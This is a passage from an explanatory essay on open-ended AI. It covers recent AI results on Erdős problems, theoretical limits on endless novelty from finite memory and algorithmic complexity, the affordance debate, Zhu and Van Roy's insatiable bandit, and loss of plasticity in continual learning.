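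At least in mathematics, these results overturn the observation that narrow questions expose a model's inability to find new and correct solutions. They don't settle the forecast of a plateau, which was about scaling on passive data alone. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning is also the first of the four routes that Hughes and colleagues recommend. The mathematical results support their position if reinforcement learning was the main cause, but count against their forecast if the improvement came mostly from a bigger model and more text.

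Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI did not explain in its August announcement how it had trained the model. Leech and colleagues also note that the company published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs. The October model used an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on each result, so some of the gain may come from longer thinking rather than training. A clean test would give the same problems to one model before and after its reinforcement learning, with equal time to think.

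### Solving problems and choosing them

People had already posed all of these problems. Many had resisted repeated attempts, so the model's developers knew that an answer would matter. Erdős alone left hundreds of open questions, and by August 2025 the mathematician Thomas Bloom had catalogued nearly 1,000 of his problems on a website, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). By the standard that Stanley and colleagues set in 2017, a system that works through such a list does only half of what is required, because it doesn't also come up with the problems.

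In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), the mathematician Lauren Williams illustrates the need to choose fruitful questions with the example of a geologist who asks for the average colour of a rock on Earth. The question has an answer, but it probably isn't worth finding. The article lists choosing a fruitful question among the tasks that AI had not yet mastered.

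The division isn't perfectly sharp. Proving a hard theorem usually means inventing smaller statements to prove on the way, so a good solver already chooses some of its own problems. AI has also started to judge importance. Leech and colleagues report that the October results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems rank highest, but those systems were ranking questions that people had already asked.

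A related doubt is how new the solutions are. The blogger vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, argues that every technique in the disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture already existed and that only the combination was original. But the same is true of a lot of good human mathematics. A better reason to doubt that the October model is open-ended is that most of its results answered separate prompts. OpenAI could have released them in almost any order, whereas an open-ended system uses earlier artifacts to reach later ones.

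For now, people supply much of that connection. OpenAI lists five papers that followed the May disproof, including one by Bloom and three colleagues showing that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results to do many new things with them. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to hand that task to machines too. A machine that took it over would need some way to tell fruitful questions from trivial ones, such as what the average colour of a rock is. Hughes and colleagues warn that, without such guidance, an open-ended system exploring all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems.

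## Can a fixed program produce endless novelty in principle?

A short program could list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms. It would go through all possible strings of symbols, shortest first, check whether each one was a valid proof, and print the conclusion if it was. Given unlimited time and memory, it would never run out of new theorems. In that sense a fixed program can produce endless novelty. But real computers have limited memory, and most of the theorems would be worthless. Theorists have therefore asked how far a finite machine can get, and whether a program's output can keep growing richer as well as longer.

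### Finite memory

A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose it is deterministic, so that each state fixes the next one, and closed, so that nothing comes in from outside. Within 2ⁿ steps it must return to an earlier state, and from there it will repeat the same loop forever.

This rules out endless novelty for any closed, deterministic computer that people could build, but the limit is usually too distant to matter. A memory of just 300 bits, less than it takes to store this sentence, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. A machine taking a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have taken only about 4 × 10³⁵ steps by now. Most rules start to loop before visiting every state, but even a rule picked at random would typically run for about 10⁴⁵ steps before repeating a state.

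Storage runs out much sooner. A one-terabyte disk holds a million programs of one megabyte each, so a system that keeps an archive will eventually have to delete something. It can still make new artifacts after that, but it may also remake deleted ones without detecting the repetition.

Some rules also start repeating long before they run out of new states. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* tested networks of 100 on/off nodes, which have about 10³⁰ possible states. Over a million steps, the ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero for sustained novelty because each one settled into a single cycle. Occasional random switches between several sets of rules raised the score in sparsely connected networks whose nodes all updated together. The benefit disappeared when the connections were uneven and the nodes updated at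 random times.

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) base a definition of open-endedness on how long a system takes to repeat. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment" that can change the organism's rule. The organism shows *unbounded evolution* if its sequence of states, or of rules, takes longer to repeat than any isolated system of the same size could. They tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. A rule sets each cell's next value from its present value and those of its two neighbours. An isolated row of *w* cells must repeat within 2ʷ steps.

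They also require *innovation*, meaning that no isolated system of that size could produce the same sequence of states under any single rule. Under a fixed rule, state 6 always has the same successor. If the environment can switch the rule, state 6 might lead to itself once and to state 4 the next time. The condition excludes cases where the environment supplies all the novelty, as when an automaton called Rule 30 keeps making new patterns because new values keep arriving at its edges. In the experiments, organisms whose rule changes depended on their own state met both conditions more often than organisms whose changes came only from outside, and this remained true as the automata got larger.

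This is a weak sense of "unbounded". An isolated row of three cells must repeat within eight steps, so a three-cell organism that first repeats after nine would count as unbounded. And if the environment is inside the same computer, the whole system is still finite. An organism of 10 bits with an environment of 290 bits must repeat within 2³⁰⁰ steps, like any other closed machine of 300 bits. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) concludes more generally that no single physical system can be an unbounded source of novelty, so any such novelty would have to come partly from outside the system.

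### What running for longer adds

A machine with unlimited memory never has to repeat itself, but its later states may contain hardly more information than its program. The usual measure of this information is *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short loop can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list can print them. Changing the programming language changes *K* by at most a constant.

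Call the system's rule *S*, its starting state *M*₀ and its state after *t* steps *M*ₜ. One way to print *M*ₜ is to write a program that contains a description of *S*, a description of *M*₀ and the number *t*, along with instructions to apply the rule *t* times and print the result. The shortest program for *M*ₜ can't be longer than this one, so

*K*(*M*ₜ) ≤ *K*(*S*) + *K*(*M*₀) + *K*(*t*) + *c*

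where *c* is the length of the instructions, which are the same for every *t*.

Only *K*(*t*) can grow during the run, and it grows very slowly. A trillion is just under 2⁴⁰, so writing it in binary takes 40 digits. The program also needs a way to mark where the number ends, which takes another 13 bits in one standard code. Running the system a million times longer adds only about 20 more digits. Round numbers need fewer bits, since "10¹²" is already a short description of a trillion.

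The system can still keep producing new states under this bound, because 40 bits are enough to give each of a trillion steps a different label. The bound applies only to closed systems. A program that reads a gigabyte of outside data could gain up to eight billion bits of complexity, and so could a program that tosses eight billion coins. *K* is highest for pure noise, such as the coin tosses, so it is a poor measure of what people want from an open-ended system.

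Something valuable can also have very low complexity. The trillionth theorem printed by the program at the start of this section has a complexity of at most 53 bits plus a constant, however deep the theorem is. A mathematician might learn a lot from being told the theorem, even though someone who could run the program instantly would learn almost nothing.

### Complexity that never falls back

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) starts with a weak definition, under which a system is open-ended if, whatever state it is in, it will later reach a more complex one. If complexity is measured by *K*, a program that prints every string of 0s and 1s in order meets this definition, because only finitely many strings fall below any given level of complexity. The researchers thought the definition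 was too easy to meet, so they also proposed a strong form.

In the strong form, complexity can drop after it has risen, but the drops must grow more slowly than the complexity itself. The measure of complexity must also treat noise as simple. One such measure is *sophistication*, which splits a near-shortest description of an object into two parts, a program that captures the object's regularities and the remaining data, and counts only the program's length. A million coin tosses have almost no sophistication, because the program only has to copy out the data.

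Hernández-Orozco and his co-authors apply this to systems that adapt to an environment. A state counts as adapted if a short program can compute the environment from it, much as a creature's genes might contain what it needs to locate food. They prove that if a system is adapted at infinitely many times and its adapted states show strong open-endedness, then no algorithm can list those times. Finding them is therefore an *undecidable* problem. The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

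The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program *D* could take any number *i* and return the time of the *i*th adapted state. We could then reconstruct that state from *D*, the system's rule and starting state, and *i*. Infinitely many values of *i* are random, meaning they have no description much shorter than themselves. For those values, we can treat *i* as the noise and everything else as the program. The program has a fixed length, so the sophistication of these states is at most a constant plus a term that grows like log log *i*, which is only about 5 when *i* is a trillion. Sophistication therefore keeps falling back almost to a constant, which contradicts the strong definition.

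The same reasoning covers the complete output of any fixed program that never repeats itself, because a program can list its own output. Adding a filter doesn't change this if the filter is also a program. For example, a program can also list all the outputs that pass a test suite.

The adapted states could avoid this limit only if no program could identify them, and this seems impossible when the system and its environment are both computable. A program could run every sufficiently short program on every state and record a success whenever one printed the environment. It would find infinitely many adapted states. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that no program can do this for a strongly open-ended system. So if every state that passes this test counts as adapted, no ordinary program in a computable environment can be strongly open-ended.

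The paper's own example adapts a model of evolution by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, in which the organisms are programs and the aim is to approximate the *busy beaver* function. BB(*n*) is the longest running time of any program of up to *n* bits that eventually stops. At each step, the system searches the programs within a certain number of mutations of the current one and keeps whichever runs longest before it stops. If nothing improves, it searches one mutation further away. One of the three complexity measures in the paper then rises by 1 with each new busy beaver value. But running this system requires determining which programs will stop, which is the halting problem, so no ordinary program can do it.

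The strong definition is also very demanding. A laboratory that published deeper and deeper discoveries but also kept publishing trivial ones would fail it. Even the program that prints every string will eventually print strings of any given sophistication, although no algorithm can find an endless supply of them. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that similar limits apply to every suitable measure of complexity, but they acknowledge that *logical depth* is a problem case. It measures how long an object takes to compute from a nearly shortest description, and the physicist Charles Bennett had already proposed an algorithm for generating deep strings.

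Engineers don't need to add undecidability to a system. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a comment on undecidability in physics, argues that undecidability limits what we can know about a system, not what the system can produce. A program can go on running whether or not anyone can prove that it will stop. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) also point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that every proof of undecidability in physics relies on some kind of infinity. For a closed machine with *n* bits of memory, the halting problem is decidable in principle, because a machine that hasn't stopped after 2ⁿ steps never will.

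### What a limited observer can learn

Kolmogorov complexity and sophistication both ignore how long a program takes to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this is why the two measures give strange results for machine learning. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Its training can be written as a short program, so by the bound above, its weights contain little more information than the program, the random seed and the number of steps. Yet the weights take up megabytes and encode a great deal of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Someone with only the training program would need thousands of hours on specialised chips to extract the same knowledge.

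Their alternative, *epiplexity*, measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. The observer looks for a program *P* that assigns a probability to each possible dataset and runs within a time limit *T*. An ideal code based on *P* needs log₂ 1/*P*(*X*) bits to record the dataset *X*. The best program, *P*\*, is the one that minimises the total

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

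where |*P*| is the program's own length in bits. The epiplexity of the data is |*P*\*|, the length of the best program. The second term, calculated with *P*\*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, which is whatever still looks random to that observer.

If Turing's Manchester program, whose replies nobody could predict, worked as well as a modern cryptographic generator, its output would look like noise to any observer whose computing time grows only as a power of the output's length. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the generator's output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Its Kolmogorov complexity is still low, because the generator and its seed are short.

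The Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells, shows how a simple rule can produce something more worthwhile. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. An observer with enough computing power can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead just by applying the rule a thousand times. An observer without that much computing power has to learn to recognise the patterns that emerge, such as *gliders*, small shapes that travel diagonally across the grid. It must also learn how fast the patterns move and what happens when they collide. The weaker observer therefore needs a longer program, and learns concepts that do not appear in the rule.

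Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, but they ran experiments on simpler cellular automata. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead, under three different rules:

| Rule | Behaviour | What the models found |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Little randomness and little structure |
| 30 | Chaotic | Maximum randomness and no structure |
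| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Some randomness and a lot of structure |

The three rules are equally short and cost the same to run, so the differences came from what the computation produced.

A further experiment with rule 54 showed that this structure can disappear when the observer has more computing power. Models that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computing power rose. Above a certain level, however, models that worked through the intermediate rows did better. The measured epiplexity then fell sharply, probably because these models had learned the short rule itself. Such a system could therefore stop being interesting to an observer who gained enough computing power. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be unusual for natural data, where more computing power generally reveals more structure.

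A learner can also need more knowledge than the process that generated its data. The author of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, while a reader has to work out the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues imitated this by hiding some of an automaton's starting cells from a language model. The model had to infer the missing cells, and it learned more structure when they hid only a few than when they hid none. The computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. They think there is probably no fixed limit on how much larger the best predictive program can be than the program that made the data, but they haven't proved it.

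So computation can create structure that a limited observer can learn from, which means a closed program can teach us something new despite the Kolmogorov bound. It is much less clear whether this can continue forever. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit as datasets get larger, assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. But they guarantee only logarithmic growth, which they call very modest, and their proof doesn't identify any actual data that behave this way. The proof also concerns a series of separate datasets rather than a single program that keeps running.

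### New uses for an engine block

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that truly open-ended evolution is impossible in any algorithmic system. Their argument is about *affordances*, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers to something with goals. An engine block is meant to drive a car, but it can also serve as a paperweight or the chassis of a tractor, and its corners can crack coconuts. Nobody could list all its possible uses in advance, and we can't deduce one use from another.

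Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works by deduction from a fixed set of categories supplied by its programmer. It can combine these in a huge number of ways, as a child can combine LEGO bricks. But someone with sticky tape and a knife can also cut the bricks into new shapes and join them in ways their makers never intended. No one could list all the resulting possibilities beforehand. Roli and colleagues believe that organisms can find such possibilities because they maintain and repair themselves, and so have needs that make some things matter to them. They think an algorithm has no goals of its own and can't recognise a new use as useful.

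They answer several objections. People still choose a neural network's input variables and the score it learns to improve, even if the network finds patterns that nobody told it to look for. A chess program's moves follow from its code, even when they surprise us. A robot might bump into the engine block by chance and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't recognise this as a step towards opening a coconut. If the task needed several such discoveries, success would depend on luck.

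Two related works take the same side. In *The world is not a theorem* (2021), Kauffman and Roli argue that set theory can't capture affordances. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), Jaeger argues that an algorithm operates in a "small world" of well-defined problems, while an organism lives in a large one, where information is scarce and often misleading and the organism must work out what is relevant.

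The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody can list the uses in advance" to "no algorithm can find them". A program doesn't need a list of uses if it has a detailed enough model of the objects. A simulation that represented LEGO bricks as solid shapes and calculated what happens when a blade cuts them would allow bricks of any shape, down to the resolution of the model. Likewise, in a simulation that included the shape and hardness of an engine block and the strength of a coconut shell, the coconut would break on the block's corner even though no programmer had written a rule about coconuts.

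Roli and colleagues would say that this use was already implicit in the simulation. But by the same standard, the uses that organisms find were already implicit in physics. Taylor had made this point four years earlier, writing that the laws of physics and chemistry always contained the extra possibilities open to living things, and evolution only had to use them.

To keep the distinction, one could claim that no computer could reproduce the physics of living things, even in principle. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates what this would involve with a machine that takes its first step in half a second, its second in a quarter of a second, and so on, finishing infinitely many steps in one second. It could compute things that no *Turing machine*, the standard idealised computer, can. Mathematics alone doesn't rule such a machine out, so whether Turing machines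 cover everything that can physically be computed is a question about physics. *Provability vs. Execution* points out that nobody has found a natural process that can compute anything a Turing machine can't.

*Closing the Loop* (2024) accepts that its model of how cells make themselves is *hypercomputational*, meaning that it can solve problems that no Turing machine can. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) describes the growth of biological complexity as a form of computation in which higher-level systems solve problems that are undecidable for the systems below them. It uses Turing's idea of an *oracle*, an imaginary device that supplies the answers to an unsolvable problem. If living things contained oracles, ordinary computers couldn't match them. But the higher-level systems could instead be settling only some cases of these problems, which an ordinary program could also do.

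Roli and colleagues also cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who they say showed that any formal model of an organism will leave out some of what the organism does. We can keep extending the model, but it will never be complete. The same is true of computer programs. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no consistent set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check can settle, for every program, whether it will stop. So this kind of incompleteness can't be what separates organisms from machines.

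Other parts of the argument are outdated or were always weak. Roli and colleagues claim that an AI agent's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and that none of its actions come from the history of its internal organisation. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replied that a language model's weights and the text it is currently processing are exactly such a history. This seems right, although it doesn't show that the model has goals of its own. Roli and colleagues also quote Andrew Wiles, who compared his search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around in dark rooms until he found each light switch, and conclude that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. In May 2026, an OpenAI model running on ordinary computers disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane, which makes that conclusion harder to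 believe than it was in 2022.

A practical version of the objection is much stronger. *Biocosmology* (2022) leaves open whether physicists merely can't predict the new structures of the living world in practice, or whether no law determines them even in principle. Unpredictability in practice is enough to cause trouble for programmers. In Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, the creatures can exploit new sources of food, but only those the designers set up as possible food. A designer who wanted the creatures to discover food for themselves would have to simulate something closer to chemistry, which takes far more computing power. Taylor suggested another solution: letting programs use the internet, where trading agents, for example, could find data sources their designers had never heard of.

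## What must the world and the learner be like for learning never to end?

A program may always find something new on the internet, but most of it won't help the program do anything better. Zhu and Van Roy asked what kind of world always has more useful knowledge to learn. They worked with *bandits*, which are among the simplest problems in which an agent has to learn by acting.

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. At each step, the agent chooses an action and receives a reward that may be partly random. Its choice doesn't change the world. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two coins. The agent picks one to toss, without knowing how often either coin lands heads. If each head earns a point, the agent has to divide its tosses between finding out which coin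 is better and using the one that looks better so far. After enough tosses it will know which is better, and more learning will gain it almost nothing.

### Measuring useful knowledge

The bit-equivalent, the information an agent needs to reach a given level of reward, has an exact definition. Write θ for the unknown facts about the world, *A* for the agent's action and ρ for the expected reward. Then

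*B*(ρ) = the smallest *I*(θ; *A*) for which E[reward] ≥ ρ

Here *I*(θ; *A*) is the *mutual information*, which measures how strongly the choice of action depends on the facts. It is zero for an agent that ignores them.

Suppose one coin always lands heads and the other always lands tails, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Guessing earns 0.5 points per toss and needs no information. Earning 1 point every time takes one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Earning 0.75 points takes only about 0.19 bits, because the agent can be wrong a quarter of the time. No agent can earn more than 1 point per toss, so the bit-equivalent never exceeds one bit.

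Zhu and Van Roy take the bit-equivalent of an agent's expected reward at each step and average it over the first *T* steps. They call a world open-ended if, for some agent, this average grows at least in proportion to *T*. Roughly, an agent that runs twice as long must earn rewards that require twice as much knowledge.

Most of the bandits researchers usually study fail this test. With ten slot machines, an agent needs to know only which one to play, and naming one of ten takes at most log 10, or about 2.3 *nats*. (Logarithms here are natural, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.) In general, if the set of actions is finite, the bit-equivalent can't exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, even if the agent learns an infinite amount. If a machine always paid out the same number, with endless decimal places, one pull would reveal infinitely many digits, but almost none of them would help the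 agent choose.

Infinitely many machines aren't enough either if their average payouts are independent draws from the same distribution. An agent can try at most *T* machines in *T* steps, and the untried ones are interchangeable. Identifying the best of *T* machines takes at most log *T* nats of information, which is 13.8 nats after a million steps and only 20.7 after a billion.

This is a demanding standard. If the machines' average payouts came from a normal distribution, the best of *T* machines would be roughly √(2 log *T*) standard deviations above the mean, which grows without limit. An agent that kept sampling new machines could therefore improve forever in a world that Zhu and Van Roy don't count as open-ended. Sigaud and colleagues, by contrast, accept logarithmic growth in the number of goals an agent discovers.

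### A world that always repays more learning

Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024), in *Exploration Unbound*, had already described a world where rewards have no upper limit and the best agent never stops exploring. But unlimited rewards and infinitely many actions don't guarantee open-endedness by the newer definition. The slot machines fail it because an agent can play only one at a time, so finding a better machine makes the previous best useless. In the *insatiable linear bandit*, which Zhu and Van Roy designed to pass their test, the agent can use all its discoveries at once.

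The insatiable bandit has infinitely many features, and at each step the agent switches on any finite number of them. Each feature has a fixed value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. The reward is the sum of the values of the features that are on, plus noise.

An untested feature therefore costs the agent 1 point on average. But about 16% of features have positive values, and an agent that knows a feature's value θ can switch it on only when it helps. The expected gain from a known feature is

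E[max(θ, 0)] = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. If we ignore the noise, testing a feature costs 1 point once and gains 0.083 points at every later step, so it pays for itself after about 12 steps. There is always another feature to test, and an agent that runs forever always has the 12 steps.

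An agent that knew 1,000 features would earn about 83 points per step. Zhu and Van Roy prove that every point of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, so this agent would need at least 167 nats, whatever method it used. If the reward per step grows in proportion to time, the bit-equivalent must grow at least as fast.

Standard methods don't achieve this. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent keeps track of how likely each possible version of the world is, draws one at random and does whatever would be best in it. This works well with two coins, because the agent tries a doubtful coin less often as evidence builds up against it. In the insatiable bandit, about 16% of the infinitely many untested features look good in any version the agent draws, so the agent tries to switch on infinitely many features, which isn't allowed. Even with a finite list of a million untested features,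 the agent would switch on about 159,000 of them. Each is worth −1 on average, so the agent would expect to lose about 159,000 points in one step.

The opposite mistake is to stick to the first *M* features. An agent that did this would have only 2^*M* possible actions, so its bit-equivalent could never exceed *M* bits (*M* log 2 nats). With 1,000 features, it could learn every value perfectly but would then stay at 83 points per step forever. AdA, whose tasks were limited in variety, may have plateaued for a similar reason.

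Zhu and Van Roy's solution is to keep widening the target. They divide time into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In an epoch of *n* steps, the agent uses Thompson sampling on only the first α*n* features, where α is a small constant. If it knew all their values, it would earn about 0.083α*n*² points over the epoch. For long epochs, having to learn the values reduces this by at most about *C*α²*n*² points, where *C* rises only slowly as α gets smaller. The reduction contains α² and the earnings only α, so the earnings are larger when α is small enough. The total reward then grows at least in proportion to *T*², and the reward per step at least in proportion to *T*. No agent can make the average bit-equivalent grow faster than this, apart from a constant factor.

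The proof's constants are very conservative. They allow only about one feature for every 18,000 steps in an epoch, whereas in the simple calculation without noise, a feature seemed to become worthwhile after 12 steps.

### What the theorem leaves out

Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandits, where the agent's actions don't affect what it encounters next. They also had to choose the schedule by hand, which they warn could make the method fragile in practice. A designer who didn't know the distribution of the features' values wouldn't know how quickly to widen the target.

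The insatiable bandit's world is also rather dull. Its features are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the value of the next, and no discovery leads to another. The millionth feature is the same kind of thing as the first. Banzhaf and colleagues would call this variation, the lowest of their three kinds of novelty.

In a second version of the bandit, the bit-equivalent can keep rising after an agent seems, from its score, to have finished learning. A logistic function limits the reward to between 0 and 1. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the world is still open-ended, using an agent that tests one new feature at every step. By their bound, the agent's expected reward passes 0.9999 within 200 steps when there is no noise. After that it can only add more nines, but each one takes more information than the last, so the bit-equivalent keeps growing.

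The theorem also assumes that the agent's memory can grow. If an agent has *n* bits of memory, facts about the world can influence its action only through those *n* bits, so the bit-equivalent of its reward can never exceed *n* bits. The same reasoning applies to any bandit problem. No machine with fixed memory can achieve open-ended learning in this sense. Finite memory also forces any closed, deterministic machine to repeat its states eventually.

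### Learning by forgetting

A machine with a full memory can still keep learning if it forgets things. Whether it should keep learning depends on the world. The *big-world hypothesis* is that, for many problems, the world is far larger than the agent. In a 2023 talk summarised by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), Khurram Javed argued that an agent in such a world couldn't represent the best policy even with infinite data.

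Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and Javed's former supervisor, thinks the hypothesis is obvious because the world contains many other agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026, he argues that an agent can only roughly approximate the world, so it has to keep adjusting its approximation to fit the part of the world it is in.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent's capacity as the amount of information about its past that it can hold, and judges the agent by how well it predicts what it will observe next. The agent's error has two parts. *Forgetting* is the loss of information that would have been useful later, so losing information that will never matter again adds no error. *Implasticity* is the failure to take in useful new information.

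A large world doesn't always require endless learning. If an agent can remember only ten tosses of a coin whose bias never changes, the first ten are as useful as the latest ten, so it may as well stop updating its memory. Kumar and colleagues therefore add the condition that even the best agent of limited capacity must keep replacing old information with new. They suggest testing agents on predicting part of the pattern produced by Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton that can carry out any computation, while the rest stays hidden.

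Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, place the agent inside its world, like a pattern of cells in the Game of Life, so it is always smaller than the world, however much capacity it has. They give the agent a goal called *interactivity*, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but knowing its past makes that behaviour easier to predict. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning. This isn't very surprising, because their practical measure of interactivity falls to zero as soon as the agent's predictions stop changing. The proof doesn't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as keeping a room warm, must learn forever.

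### What counts as never stopping?

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) defines the problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. It describes an agent as searching through a set of basic behaviours. The agent stops learning if it permanently adopts one of them, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains.

Whether a learner ever stops depends on which behaviours count as basic. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. If that rule is one of the basic behaviours, the thermostat has already settled on it. If the only basic behaviours are "always on" and "always off", the thermostat keeps switching between them and so counts as a learner that never stops.

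Kumar and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by asking how much reward an agent with limited computing power earns per step over an unlimited time. They describe an agent that predicts electricity prices and trains a new neural network each month on the past year's data. It never stops learning, but it keeps nothing from more than a year ago, so it can't build up skills that take longer to develop.

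An agent can therefore keep learning forever without improving forever. The electricity agent, for example, could adapt for a century and be no better at the end than at the start.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Even when there is more worth learning, ordinary training can make a neural network less able to learn it. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. It differs from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new damages what a network learned earlier.

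Psychologists had noticed the problem by about 2000, but Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained networks to tell apart two classes of picture from the ImageNet database, then another two, and so on, drawing from 1,000 classes. The tasks did not get harder on average. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a simple linear network, and sometimes worse.

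Reinforcement learning can fail completely. A simulated ant learning to walk with a standard algorithm improved for about 3 million training steps before its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing every attempt, although the ground had not changed. Most units in its network had become *dormant*, or hardly ever active.

Dohare and colleagues found two remedies that worked well. One penalises large weights. The other, *continual backpropagation*, regularly gives fresh random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units. They write that this keeps a network plastic "indefinitely", but their ImageNet runs lasted about 5,000 tasks.

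These networks were small by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned.

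At first, practice in other languages often helped. Eventually every model became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million parameters lasted until the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point where the decline began:

number of 5-billion-token blocks = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

where *P* is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. For a trillion, it would predict one after roughly 540 trillion, but this extends the fit more than 3,000-fold beyond the largest model tested. The losses were also mild. The largest model had become more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese before it started to decline, and the researchers describe the effect as relatively small.

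Abrupt changes of task probably make the problem worse. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found less loss of plasticity when the data changed gradually, as they often do in reality. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained three of their smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these declined too. It took 475 billion tokens of the mixture for a model with 27 million parameters to do worse than in its first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages were presented in turn.

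Nobody has found a single cause of this loss of plasticity. One possible cause is growth in a network's weights, because a training step of the same size then changes the network less. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the effective learning rate again can restore much of the network's early ability to learn. *FIRE* (2026) lists other warning signs, including dormant units and a loss of variety in what the units represent. In the language models, however, neither weight growth nor dormant units consistently matched the decline. More than 95% of the units in one layer of a medium-sized model went dormant, but the smaller model that lost the most plasticity showed no similar rise in dormant units in its later cycles.

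Networks without nonlinear units seem to avoid the problem. In an experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues, a deep linear network sustained its interactivity while an ordinary nonlinear one collapsed. The result is a useful clue, but a deep linear network is a poor replacement for a nonlinear one because it can represent only linear functions, however many layers it has.

Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from experience. They want to combine continual backpropagation with a separate learning rate for every weight, so that new examples change only the relevant parts of a network. Sutton says in the interview that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" this way. His claim is a prediction, because he and Javed still have to develop the combined method, which they hope to do over the next couple of years.

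Loss of plasticity doesn't have to end an open-ended system, because the outer loop can discard the affected network and train a new one. Dohare and colleagues describe this as the usual way to add a lot of new data, though it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Replacing the network wouldn't erase an archive of programs or proofs, since the archive is stored outside it.

### Memory, computing power and energy

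Replacing networks doesn't remove the limit on what a system of fixed size can know. Kumar and colleagues (2024) suggest that, in a realistic big world, an agent's lowest possible error should fall as a power of its capacity. In the simplest case, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the capacity. An agent could therefore keep improving without end, but only if its capacity kept growing.

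An agent's computing needs can grow faster than its rewards. In the insatiable bandit, the agent sees only the total reward, so its estimates of different features depend on each other, and an exact method has to store how each pair is related. This takes about half a million numbers for 1,000 features and 500 billion for a million, so memory grows a million-fold for a 1,000-fold increase in reward. Approximations could reduce the memory and computation needed, but Zhu and Van Roy's proof doesn't cover them.

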